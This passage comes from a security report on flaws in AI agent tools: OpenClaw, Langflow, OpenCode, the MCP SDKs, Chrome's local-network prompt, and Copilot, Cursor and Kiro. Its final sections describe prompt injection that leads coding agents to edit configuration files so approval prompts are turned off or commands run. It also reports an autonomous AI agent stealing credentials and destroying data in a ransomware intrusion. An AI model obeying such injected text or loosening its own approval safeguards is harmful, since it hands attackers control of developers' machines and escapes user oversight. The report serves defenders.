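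That lower score is for an attacker who already has local access and some privileges, which does not fit the advisory's description of an attack through a malicious web page. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a version 4 score of 7.5 from the company VulnCheck. VulnCheck treats the attack as coming over the network, which better fits the demonstrated attack.

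Neither of OpenClaw's advisories reports that anyone exploited these flaws against real users. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the gateway kept no record of failed guesses from the loopback address, and an attacker with a stolen token could have looked much like the owner in any other records.

### The fix in version 2026.2.25

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, released within 24 hours of Oasis's report. OpenClaw's advisory, Luz and NVD all give this version, as does the changelog in OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain*, the code change that made the fix. Some accounts instead name 2026.2.26, which was the next release.

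The fix addressed all three weaknesses. The gateway now treats any connection with an Origin header as coming from a browser, whatever client ID it sends, and checks the origin before the credential. This works because the browser adds the header itself and a page's script cannot remove it. Ordinary local programs usually don't send the header, so the command line works as before.

This also blocks the second half of the earlier attack, because a page on an outside site can no longer connect directly to the local gateway through the user's browser, even with a stolen token.

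The gateway also limits failed logins from browsers on the loopback address. It counts them separately, so a malicious page can't lock out the command line. Browser clients other than the control page and the web chat now need the user's approval to pair.

The Origin check alone would have stopped Luz's attack. The other two changes matter for pages that pass it. According to the updated documentation, users have to list allowed origins only if they expect browser clients from outside the loopback address. So a page from another program on the same machine can apparently still try to log in, but it can no longer make unlimited guesses.

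The fix exempted connections that arrived with a proxy's headers from the new Origin check. The exemption was meant to keep the gateway working for users who place it behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside connections, often handles the login, and forwards the connections to the gateway.

About two weeks later, OpenClaw disclosed that this exemption was a flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), if the gateway relied on the proxy to authenticate users, a page from an untrusted site could connect through the proxy and inherit the user's identity, so the attacker needed no token or password. In testing, such a page obtained administrator scope and read sensitive configuration. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32302* gives the flaw a score of 8.1. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has checked the origin of every browser connection, including those that arrive through a proxy.

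The check thus expanded in three stages:

| Version | Connections whose Origin header the gateway checked |
|---|---|
| At the time of depthfirst's report in January | None |
| 2026.2.24 | Those that identified themselves as the control page or web chat |
| 2026.2.25 | Also all other direct connections from browsers |
| 2026.3.11 | All connections from browsers, including those through a proxy |

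The advisories do not identify the release that introduced the partial check. Version 2026.2.1 may already have had it. Zeroverse AI found no check in that version, but it examined the code for accepting connections and verifying credentials, and the partial check was in the code that handles a client's messages. Even if that version did have the partial check, it would not have stopped someone with a stolen token, who could have used the command line's client ID as Luz did.

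### Related flaws in other parts of OpenClaw

Several other parts of OpenClaw trusted any connection from the loopback address. One is a local server that lets the agent control a web browser through ordinary HTTP requests. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* explains that malicious sites could send requests to this server to open tabs or change cookies. Version 2026.2.12 had added a login to these routes, according to *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12*, and version 2026.2.14 began to reject cross-site requests that change anything. OpenClaw therefore had a general origin check on this server at least 11 version numbers before it had one on its main gateway.

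The connector for BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessages, accepted any message from the loopback address without requiring a password. GitLab notes that a reverse proxy on the same machine also connects from that address, so an attacker on the internet could send fake messages to the agent through the proxy, without needing the user's browser. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.12.

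OpenClaw kept finding places where its software accepted gateway addresses without enough checks, as the control page had. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) reports that the agent's own gateway tool accepted an address chosen by an attacker until version 2026.2.14. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) reported that the command-line setup for remote gateways saved an address discovered on the network without asking the user to confirm it, and could then send credentials there.

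GitLab's advisory *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (July 2026) describes a feature that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address chosen by the model. The confirmation dialog added in January protected only the control page, so it could not prevent any of these problems.

Other flaws let clients skip authentication checks. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway skipped its device check if a client supplied a token, without first verifying that the token was valid. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8. Until version 2026.4.22, anyone who could reach the control page's server could read some of its configuration without a token, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v*.

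## Langflow: code-running endpoints open to the internet

Most of the attacks on MCP Inspector, the Claude Code extension and OpenClaw needed a developer to open a malicious page. If the server is on the internet, an attacker can send it requests directly. Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had two flaws that let strangers run code on such a server without logging in (CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-33017, both CVSS 9.8). These attacks didn't need a model to follow injected text. Attackers exploited both, and criminals were still using the first flaw more than a year after Langflow fixed it.

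### Why Langflow runs its users' code

Langflow users build an agent, which Langflow calls a flow, by connecting components on a screen. One component might receive a chat message, another might send it to a model, and a third might search a database. Each component is Python code that users can edit, and they can also write their own. The server runs this code when it builds the flow.

A fixed set of components would be safer, but it would limit users to the services Langflow's developers had thought of. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an account of the first flaw for the security company Horizon3, Sunkavally (2025) writes that Langflow offers "remote code execution as a feature" to every logged-in user. By design, Langflow does not sandbox this code.

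The login is therefore the main barrier between a stranger and the machine. Sunkavally doubted four earlier CVE reports about Langflow because they seemed to assume that the owner had turned the login off or the attacker already had a password. He looked for a flaw that an attacker could exploit with the login turned on.

### A validator that ran the code it was checking

Within minutes of opening Langflow's source code, Sunkavally found an endpoint (an address at which a server accepts one kind of request) for checking whether Python code was valid. It did not require a login, and it executed parts of the code it received.

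A program can check the syntax of Python code by parsing it, without running it. After parsing the code, Langflow also loaded any modules the code imported and executed any function definitions.

When Python executes a function definition, it immediately evaluates some expressions attached to that definition, though it runs the function's body only when something calls it. An attacker could put commands in those expressions, and the server would run them without calling the function.

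Langflow 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, fixed the flaw by requiring a login for the endpoint. The developers had merged the fix into the public code on 5 March, so anyone following the code could have noticed the flaw 26 days before the release. Someone published a working exploit on 9 April, two days after the CVE entry appeared.

The login requirement blocked unauthenticated users, but the validator still executed code. According to Resecurity, the developers removed that execution only in the 1.10.1 release branch, to fix a later flaw in the same function (CVE-2026-0770). The validator now compiles the code to check its syntax without running the code.

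### Botnets, cryptocurrency miners and ransomware

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and federal civilian agencies must deal with each one by a set date. CISA added the first Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025 and set a deadline of 26 May, according to CISA data reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

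*Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* (Ibrahim, Zahravi and colleagues, 2025), a June report for the security company Trend Micro, found that attackers were adding Langflow servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The attackers used the flaw to run scripts that downloaded and installed the Flodrix malware (The Hacker News, *New Flodrix Botnet Variant*, 2025). Its operators could then use the servers to flood other systems with traffic, which any server with a good connection can do, whether or not it runs agents.

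*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) describes intrusions by two other attackers, which the security company VulnCheck recorded on vulnerable Langflow servers it had set up as decoys. One attacker got in through a different Langflow flaw and ran a program that collected passwords and access keys. The other got in through CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026, more than a year after the fix, then installed cryptocurrency-mining software, turned off the machine's audit log and began scanning for more targets.

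In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation it named JADEPUFFER, which also began by exploiting CVE-2025-3248. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) summarizes Sysdig's finding that an autonomous AI agent carried out the intrusion. The agent collected credentials for cloud services and AI providers, moved on to other systems and destroyed production data.

By August 2026, Reiter and colleagues had counted 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited, up from one at the start of the year. VulnCheck's decoys had recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts using three of these flaws, including CVE-2025-3248. All of these attempts were against decoys, and one attacker can make thousands, so the total doesn't measure the number of victims.

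The number of exposed servers also seems fairly small. In April 2025, Sunkavally cited a count of more than 500 from Censys, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Reiter and colleagues found hundreds still vulnerable in 2026. Together, these reports are good evidence that several groups attacked Langflow servers repeatedly and for different purposes, but they don't show how many organizations were harmed.

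### Public flows that accepted a visitor's code

The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a feature for sharing flows. A user who has built a chatbot can make it public so that others can talk to it. The endpoint that builds public flows therefore has to work without a login.

The endpoint was supposed to build the flow that the owner had saved, but NVD explains that it also accepted a flow definition sent with the request and used that instead. Since a flow contains Python code, an attacker could send their own code, which the server ran without a sandbox. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 9.3 under version 4.

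The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which they could get from a shared link. If the server had no public flow, they could often create one. According to the advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), Langflow's default settings automatically gave any visitor an administrator's token.

CVE-2026-33017 partly repeats the error behind CVE-2025-3248. In both cases, an endpoint that required no login passed a stranger's code to the Python interpreter. Requiring a login would fix the second flaw but break public sharing, so the advisory instead recommended that the endpoint stop accepting flow definitions. Visitors could still send chat messages, but the server would run only the owner's code.

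Langflow's structure makes this kind of error easy to repeat. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking AI Orchestration* found no fault in the login itself, but each endpoint that requires a login has to declare it. For every endpoint left open, the developers have to know whether anything it calls can eventually run code. For public flows, this meant tracing the ten steps that the advisory lists between the request and the interpreter.

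Levin (2026) notes in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* that automated scanners produce many false alarms because running users' code is Langflow's core function. To avoid these, a scanner has to work out who supplied the code as well as where the server executes it.

### How soon attackers exploited the second flaw

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that exploitation began within 20 hours of the advisory. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and the first attempt came at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig recorded the attacks on vulnerable Langflow servers it had set up as decoys with several cloud providers a few hours after the advisory.

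Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded exploitation attempts from six IP addresses. Four sent identical test commands and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same collection server, so they may have belonged to a second operator. About 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker began copying the Langflow server's environment variables, where users often keep database passwords and keys for cloud services and model providers.

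The 20-hour figure is the time until Sysdig's decoys first recorded an attack. Someone may have attacked another server sooner, and decoys set up after the advisory could not have detected any attacks before it.

Attackers may also have had much longer than 20 hours to prepare, because Levin had described the same flaw and outlined an exploit five weeks before the advisory. Sysdig says they built their exploits from the advisory alone, since no public demonstration code existed, but they could have used Levin's outline. The timing suggests only that the advisory prompted the scanning.

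Users had no complete fix to install when the attacks began. Public sources listed version 1.8.2 as safe, but when Engelberg and Ouzan tested it for the security company JFrog, the exploit still worked (*Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). NVD now lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that version to 14 April.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Levin describes the flaw publicly |
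| 17 March | Langflow's advisory appears |
| 18 March | Sysdig's decoys record the first attack |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to its catalog |
| 26 March | JFrog reports that version 1.8.2 is still vulnerable |
| 8 April | CISA's deadline for federal agencies |
| 14 April | Langflow releases version 1.9.0 |

The federal deadline passed six days before the fixed version was released. Until that release, an agency could comply only by limiting the risk another way or by no longer using Langflow. Sysdig advised users to block access to the endpoint or turn off public flows.

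### OpenCode: the same missing login on a local server

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a similar flaw on the developer's own machine (CVE-2026-22812, CVSS 8.8). NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* explains that OpenCode automatically started an HTTP server that required no authentication and ran any shell command it received. Other programs on the machine could use the server, and so could any website the developer visited, because OpenCode's CORS settings were too permissive.

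OpenCode fixed the flaw in version 1.0.216. According to the advisory text reproduced by Strobes, the person who found it had emailed the project on 17 November 2025 and received no reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) dates the public entry to 12 January 2026.

CISA judged that both OpenCode's flaw and the first Langflow flaw give an attacker total control, but it rated the likelihood of attack very differently. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248 (GCVE-0-2025-3248)* (2025) shows that CISA classed the Langflow flaw as actively exploited and easy to automate. CISA noted only a demonstration for OpenCode's flaw and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, according to the record published by MITRE, which runs the CVE program.

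CISA made the OpenCode assessment the day after disclosure, so it doesn't rule out later exploitation. The difference in automation is more lasting, because an attacker can find exposed Langflow servers by scanning the internet, but a website can attack OpenCode only when a developer running it visits the page.

### Whether exposed servers are the owner's fault

One defense of products like Langflow is that nobody should put them on the open internet. A tool that runs its users' code is always dangerous if strangers can use it. Sunkavally advises caution about exposing any recently developed AI tool, and suggests putting those that must be reachable on an isolated network or behind a company-wide login. Reiter and colleagues acknowledge that Langflow publishes security guidance, which many new users probably skip.

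The defense doesn't work for CVE-2026-33017, because the flaw was in a feature meant for outsiders. Reiter and colleagues point out that Langflow lets owners share a flow with people who have neither the software installed nor a key. Using this feature as intended exposed the owner. The defense is also weak for CVE-2025-3248, since owners who turned on the login could reasonably have expected it to protect an endpoint that executed code.

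This argument is more convincing for owners who left automatic login on and then opened the server to the internet. Fixing individual endpoints would not have protected them, because any visitor could become an administrator, and administrators are allowed to run code. But automatic login was the default, which is convenient for people trying Langflow on a laptop but dangerous if they later move the same setup to a cloud server.

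It is unclear how many exposed servers used this default. Sunkavally says most had authentication turned on but gives no figures. A safe default also doesn't prevent every mistake, since many OpenClaw gateways ended up on public servers despite having one.

Langflow could disable automatic login whenever the server accepts connections from other machines. People trying the software on their own computers would notice no difference, but anyone who wanted to put it online would have to set up a login first.

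## Checks in the server and the browser that close the network route

Attacks on the network route succeed when a server carries out a client's requests without checking the client's identity. Developers can add six protections to the server, each stopping or limiting some attackers but not others. Browsers have also begun to ask for the user's permission before a public website can contact the local machine. This helps servers that have no protection of their own, but only against web pages, and only if the user refuses.

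### What each server-side check proves

Listening only on the loopback address blocks direct connections from other machines, but it doesn't show which local program connected or on whose behalf. The connection may come from an untrusted website's script running in the browser, or from a reverse proxy forwarding a request from the internet.

Some local servers don't need a network address and can instead use a channel that web pages can't connect to. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends standard input and output, so that only the program that started the server can access it. Another option is a Unix domain socket, a connection point that programs open like a file and that the operating system can restrict to certain users.

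Checking the Host header stops DNS rebinding, because a page's script can't remove the attacker's domain from it. But an ordinary request from a malicious page to 127.0.0.1 has an acceptable Host header, so this check doesn't stop cross-site request forgery. It also doesn't stop programs other than browsers, which can put any name in the header.

A server should check the Origin header for every client, including those that claim not to be browsers. OpenClaw's gateway once failed to check it for clients that made this claim. The server also has to compare the whole origin. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis at Radboud University, describes an ASUS driver program that only checked that the name contained the company's domain, so an attacker could pass the check with a longer domain that included it.

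Browsers omit the Origin header from some GET requests, which normally only fetch data, so a server should never run a command in response to a GET request. Programs other than browsers can omit or forge the header. Many servers accept requests without it so that command-line programs work, and on those servers the check can't keep out someone on the same network.

A session token proves that the client has the secret but doesn't identify who is using it, so anyone who steals the token also passes the check. The client should send the token explicitly, in a header or its first message, because a browser may automatically attach a cookie to a request that a malicious page triggered.

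The server also has to check that the token was meant for it. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services, because an attacker could steal a token from one service and use it at another. The guidance also warns against treating other identifiers as credentials. The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart ID. Someone else may obtain or guess the handle, so the server has to verify separately that it belongs to the user making the request.

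A limit on failed logins slows down attackers who guess passwords. It has to cover every address, including the loopback address, which OpenClaw had exempted. The server should also count failures from browsers separately, or a malicious page could lock out the owner's programs by deliberately failing to log in.

Finally, developers can limit what each token allows. A token that can read conversations but not change settings is less useful to a thief. This works only if the client can't use the token to lift its own restrictions, as an attacker could with OpenClaw's administrator token. Even then, a thief can do whatever the token allows, including running shell commands if the client needs to run them.

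### What the MCP specification requires

The security rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the July revision that covers servers reached over HTTP, make only the Origin check mandatory, and a server has to return an error only if the header is "present and invalid". The rules recommend listening only on the loopback address and authenticating clients, and they don't mention the Host header.

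A server that listens on every network interface and has no authentication can therefore follow the mandatory rule and still accept a request from another machine on its network, because the request has no Origin header.

The specification presents the Origin check as a defense against DNS rebinding, and the check should work better under the July revision than under earlier ones. After rebinding, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site, and browsers generally don't add an Origin header to GET requests within one site. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol still had servers accept GET requests as well as POST requests, which carry data to the server. The July revision removed the GET endpoint. Browsers do add the header to POST requests, so the server will receive the attacker's domain in it.

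The July revision also requires clients that call a tool to copy its name into a header. A company's proxy can then inspect requests, and perhaps block certain tools, without reading the whole message. A malicious client could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message, so the server has to compare the two names.

### Protection that the development kits left off

Developers often build Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol for them. The protocol's June 2025 revision required servers to validate the Origin header, but the project's own TypeScript and Python SDKs left their protection against DNS rebinding off by default until December.

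NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* covers the TypeScript kit, and its *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* covers the Python kit. Both entries appeared on 2 December 2025 with a CVSS score of 7.6. A server was vulnerable if it used HTTP and ran on localhost without authentication, and its developer had not turned the protection on. A malicious website could then call the server's tools and read its data. Servers that used standard input and output were not affected.

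MCP's guidance already advised against running an HTTP server locally without authentication, so a developer who followed it was not exposed. But the kits made this advice easy to ignore, because a server built with the default settings worked normally and showed no sign that it lacked protection.

Version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit and version 1.23.0 of the Python kit turned the protection on, but not for every server. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-w48q-cv73-mx4w* (2025), the TypeScript kit protects servers that listen on localhost and are created with one of its helper functions. Developers who write their own setup for Express, a web framework, have to add the Host check themselves. The Python kit has a similar exception, and CIRCL's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2025) advises developers who use the kit's lower-level components to configure the protection explicitly.

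The same problem later appeared in two libraries for the Go programming language. NVD's *CVE-2026-34742 Detail* reports that the official Go kit left the protection off before version 1.4.0, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) dates the advisory to 1 April. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 27 August, states that a separate library, mcp-go, had no Host header check before version 0.56.0. One of mcp-go's two HTTP connection types also accepted any origin by default. VulnCheck's *mcp-go before 0.56.0 Missing Host Header Validation Enables DNS Rebinding* credits the discovery to Avishai Gonen of Pluto Security.

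A fix in a kit reaches users slowly because each server's developer has to adopt the new version, and then each user has to update the server.

### Chrome's permission prompt

A browser can protect servers whose developers have added none of these checks. Chrome's Local Network Access prompt, introduced in version 142 in October 2025, asks for the user's permission before a public website can send requests to the user's machine or to other devices on the local network. It also applies when a page on the local network tries to reach the user's machine.

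According to Chrome (2025), the prompt is meant to prevent cross-site request forgery against routers and other devices, and to make it harder for websites to identify users by what is on their local network. A few days earlier, in June 2025, researchers had disclosed that Android apps from Meta and Yandex had been running local servers that collected identifiers from web pages, which let the companies link people's browsing to their apps. Van Ieperen suggests that this disclosure sped up adoption of the standard.

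Google's earlier plan would have required local servers to opt in. Van Ieperen points out that the plan could not have stopped this kind of tracking, because an app that cooperates with a website can opt in. Under the new system, the user decides whether to grant permission. A website can't exempt itself, although administrators can grant or refuse the permission in advance on computers they manage.

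Only pages loaded over a secure connection can ask for the permission, but the rule against mixed content stops those pages from making insecure requests. Many local devices can't obtain the certificates needed for HTTPS, so the rule would have blocked requests to them even with the user's consent. Chrome therefore relaxes the rule if it can tell in advance that a request is going to a local device, for example because the page uses a private IP address for it.

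Before the launch, Thompson (2025) estimated in *Intent to Ship* that at most 0.004% of page loads would still run into this conflict. A bug that could break the login pages of some public Wi-Fi networks on Android delayed the launch from version 141 to 142. After the release, a developer reported that users of some internal company sites could no longer renew their logins through Microsoft's authentication library. The problem involved login pages embedded in other pages, which don't receive the permission automatically.

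At first the permission prompt didn't cover WebSockets, which both the Claude Code extension and OpenClaw's gateway used. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) proposed adding them, arguing that local WebSockets were open to many of the same attacks. Chrome developer Hubert Chao told a reviewer that about 0.1% of page loads involved a WebSocket connection to a local address, though he thought fraud-detection scripts inflated the figure. He said these pages would trigger the prompt but wouldn't necessarily break, and he expected trouble mainly when the connection came from an embedded page or a background script.

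A second counter measured connections that the mixed-content rule would block because Chrome couldn't tell in advance that they were local. Chao reported a value of 0.0001 or lower, apparently also a percentage. Ordinary requests have an option for specifying where they are going, but WebSockets had no equivalent. ChromeStatus, Google's list of browser features, includes a proposal to add one.

Google delayed the WebSocket restrictions several times after talking to developers, and tested them on half of Chrome's beta users. Google released them in Chrome 147 on 7 April 2026, with an emergency switch to turn them off if they broke too much.

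### Connections the prompt doesn't cover

According to Chrome (2026), version 147 also extended the prompt to WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets. That version still did not restrict main-frame navigation, in which the whole tab moves to a new address. Users need main-frame navigation to open pages such as their router's settings. But it also sends a request, so a local server that acts on requests without checking them remains at risk.

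Google had also planned to cover WebRTC, which browsers use for direct audio and video connections, but the notes for version 147 don't list it. Android apps that display web pages through the system's WebView component get the permission automatically, because WebView had no way for apps to grant new permissions. Chrome also doesn't restrict pages opened from a file on the user's disk, which it treats like pages from localhost.

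ChromeStatus lists a further change from Google that applies the permission to Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads, so that websites can't use it to avoid the prompt.

### Firefox, Safari and Edge

Mozilla began rolling out the same kind of prompt in desktop Firefox with version 151. On Android, the restrictions were still off by default in the test version that van Ieperen examined in February.

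Safari appears to be furthest behind on the prompt, since in July 2026 developers of its WebKit engine were still preparing for wider restrictions. Van Ieperen reports that Apple has said it intends to support the standard, but Google's proposal for WebSockets, also from February, listed no signal from WebKit.

Edge, which is built on Chromium, has its own Local Network Access restrictions, and van Ieperen cites a Microsoft guide that helps websites adapt to them. Brave, also based on Chromium, already had a separate permission for access to localhost.

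### The Radboud test of the standard

van Ieperen tested the standard in two ways. He first looked for connections that avoided the prompt in Chrome and in a test version of Firefox, using special addresses and other protocols. He then visited 45,000 popular websites with an automated copy of Chrome 143 to find out which ones contacted local addresses, and recorded all network traffic so that he would also notice requests that Chrome's own tools don't show.

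The prompt now appeared for the address 0.0.0.0, which had bypassed Chrome's earlier restrictions, and for its IPv6 equivalent. Van Ieperen concludes that the prompt is effective against traditional DNS rebinding. He limits this conclusion to the traditional form because the standard doesn't cover main-frame navigation.

He did find that a website could pass a short identifier to a cooperating app without permission, because Chrome asked the user too late while connecting. He recommends that Chrome ask before it starts setting up an encrypted connection. This weakness matters for tracking, where a few bytes are enough to identify someone. It doesn't let a page control an ordinary gateway, which would need to receive and act on a complete command.

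In the crawl, he counted 73 attempts by popular websites to reach local addresses, so at most about one site in 600 made one. Most came from bot detection, developers' mistakes, or websites trying to contact their own desktop app. The mistakes included links to images on a private server that visitors couldn't reach. One Chinese app store sent requests that could have carried identifiers to an app, but he couldn't establish their purpose. A crawl like this is likely to miss requests sent only when a user logs in.

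These results suggest that most users will rarely see the prompt, but when they do, the site will often have no good reason to ask. Van Ieperen worries that people will get used to accepting it, especially those who don't understand the technical question. He also notes that none of the 45,000 sites tested whether they already had the permission, which would let them explain the request before the prompt appears.

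### Attacks and checks compared

The table shows which attacks each check would stop if it were the server's only protection. It assumes a long random token and a current version of Chrome. It leaves out login limits, which only slow guessing, and token restrictions, which only reduce the damage.

| Attack | Loopback only | Host check | Origin check | Session token | Browser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
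| Forged request from a web page | No | No | Yes, for POST requests | Yes | If the user refuses, except for main-frame navigation |
| DNS rebinding | No | Yes | Yes, for POST requests | Yes | If the user refuses, except for main-frame navigation |
| WebSocket from a web page | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the user refuses |
| Neighbor on the same network | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another program on the machine | No | No | No | Unless the program can read the token | No |
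| Stolen token | Only from other machines | Only after DNS rebinding | Only from web pages | No | Only from web pages, if the user refuses |

The session token stops more attacks than any other check, but it gives no protection once someone steals it. The other checks still limit where the thief can use it. A server that listens only on the loopback address and checks both headers will reject the token from another machine or an untrusted web page, so the thief would need a program on the user's machine. With these checks in place, stealing OpenClaw's token would not have been enough to take over a local gateway.

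Owners who control their agent from another machine can't rely on the loopback address in this way, so it is more important for them to limit what each token allows and to replace tokens that may have leaked.

Attacks from a program on the same machine are the hardest to block. If the program runs with the user's permissions, it can probably read the token wherever the user's client stores it. But the program may be a legitimate one that an attacker is exploiting. Model Context Protocol warns that a malicious MCP server can supply web addresses for a client to fetch during login, and that some may lead to services on the client's machine. Because the client isn't a browser, its request triggers no browser prompt and may have no Origin header. A session token would still block the request, because the client doesn't have the token for the other service.

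Unlike the server-side checks, the browser prompt protects old servers that will never receive a fix, and it does so with a single browser update. But it can't replace authentication, because it doesn't stop a neighbor or another program from reaching the server, and the server's developer can't be sure that every user's browser has it. Administrators can also grant the permission to all websites with one setting.

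A user who refuses every unexpected request is well protected against malicious pages, but some requests are legitimate. Plex, for example, lets people use its public website to watch films stored on a server at home, so its users have reason to accept. The permission belongs to the website, so if an attacker gets a script onto a site the user has allowed, the script can contact local servers without another prompt. A gateway that requires a session token would still reject the script's requests.

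## Copilot, Cursor and Kiro: injected instructions that change the agent's own settings

A session token blocks unauthorized access to an agent's gateway, but it doesn't protect against hostile text that the agent reads while it works. Coding agents rely heavily on approval prompts to defend against such text. Researchers found that injected text could bypass these prompts in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773, CVSS 7.8), the code editor Cursor (CVE-2025-54135, CVSS 8.6) and Amazon's editor Kiro (CVE-2026-10591, CVSS 8.8). In each case, the agent edited a configuration file, and the edit either turned the prompts off or made the editor run a command itself. All three vendors have released fixes.

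### From a file edit to a command

The three products generally asked the user before the agent ran a shell command, but they let it write many files without asking. An attacker could use this difference in four steps:

1. The developer asks the agent for something routine, such as an explanation of a source file or a summary of a web page.
2. The text that the agent reads contains an instruction to add an entry to a configuration file.
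3. The model requests the ordinary file-writing tool, and the agent's software changes the file without an effective approval step.
4. The editor loads the changed file and applies the new entry.

If the new settings entry turns off approval, the model must still follow a further instruction to request the attacker's command through the shell tool. If the entry names a program to start, the editor starts it without further action by the model. Training a model to refuse suspicious shell commands would not help in the second case, because the model never requests one.

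### GitHub Copilot: the setting that turned off approval

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, runs as an agent inside VS Code. In Embrace The Red's report *GitHub Copilot*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger observed that Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval. It saved the changes to disk immediately, so the developer could review them only afterwards.

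Rehberger then looked for VS Code features that took their settings from the project folder. He found one that made Copilot approve all of its own tool calls, including shell commands. Copilot could therefore edit the file that determined whether it needed permission, and the change took effect immediately. The feature was experimental, but the standard version of VS Code included it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

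In Rehberger's demonstration, the hostile instruction was in a source code file that the developer asked Copilot about. Copilot changed the setting and then opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. Rehberger chose a source file because it was easy to test, and notes that the instruction could also come from a web page or an MCP server's output. He also tried writing it in invisible characters, which sometimes worked but was much less reliable. VS Code usually warns about such characters.

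He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, later told him that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix on 12 August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had reported the same flaw, and a third researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found it independently. Since several people found it at about the same time, an attacker could plausibly have found it too, although CISA knew of no exploitation the day after the fix, according to MITRE's copy of the CVE record.

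Microsoft's description, reproduced in stack.watch's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), explains little about the missing check. It classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input without neutralizing special characters. In Rehberger's attack, Copilot wrote a valid setting to a file it was allowed to edit, which did not depend on special characters. The affected product is also a little unclear. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12, but Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different Microsoft editor.

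When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he found other files that caused similar problems, including the project's task definitions and its list of MCP servers. He also points out that developers often use several agents in one project. An agent that can't loosen its own restrictions may still be able to loosen another's, so each vendor has to protect its competitors' configuration files as well as its own.

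In a November 2025 post collected by Intruder, Marzuk wrote that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had released another under CVE-2025-64660.

### Cursor: a Slack message that started a program

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025), written for the security group Aim Labs, describes the attack on Cursor, which began in the workplace messaging service Slack. The developer had connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server, and the attacker posted a message in a public channel. When Cursor fetched the message, its text caused the model to add an entry to mcp.json, the file that lists the developer's MCP servers and the command that starts each one.

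Cursor started any new server in this file as soon as its entry appeared. It presented the edit as a suggestion the developer could accept or reject, but it had already saved the edit to disk. The attacker's command therefore ran before the developer could reject the edit. In Aim Labs' demonstration, the command only created an empty file.

Cursor's advisory (GCVE, 2025) describes a different gap. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing dotfile (a file, usually for settings, whose name or folder begins with a dot) but not before it created one. If a project had no mcp.json of its own, the agent could create one without asking.

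Abu's example concerns the mcp.json in the developer's home folder, while the advisory refers to the one in the project. Both accounts may be correct, because the developer must already have configured the Slack server somewhere, and if that was in the home folder, the project could still have lacked its own mcp.json. Asking the developer before the agent creates the file would fix the flaw the advisory describes, but it would not stop Abu's attack if Cursor still saved the edit before the developer accepted or rejected it.

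According to the advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, an attacker would have to chain the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". This wording could make the attack sound less likely than it is, since every agent that reads outside text may be open to injection. But it correctly identifies the unapproved write as the part Cursor could fix.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. Aim Labs names version 1.3 as the fix, and The Hacker News (2025) dates its release to 29 July. Cursor's advisory lists 1.3.9 instead, so that is the safer version to rely on.

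Check Point Research found another weakness, which it called MCPoison, in how Cursor handled the same kind of file. Cursor asked the developer to approve an MCP server once and then kept trusting it, even if someone later replaced the command in its entry. In a shared project, a person with permission to change the file could wait for colleagues to approve a harmless server and then substitute a malicious command, which would run each time those colleagues opened the project. An approval therefore has to expire when the command changes.

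### Kiro: a task that runs when the folder opens

Amazon built Kiro on VS Code, and Kiro inherited VS Code's tasks feature. Developers use tasks to store commands they run often, such as the command that builds a program, and can set a task to run whenever someone opens the project folder. The tasks.json file in the project's .vscode folder defines these tasks.

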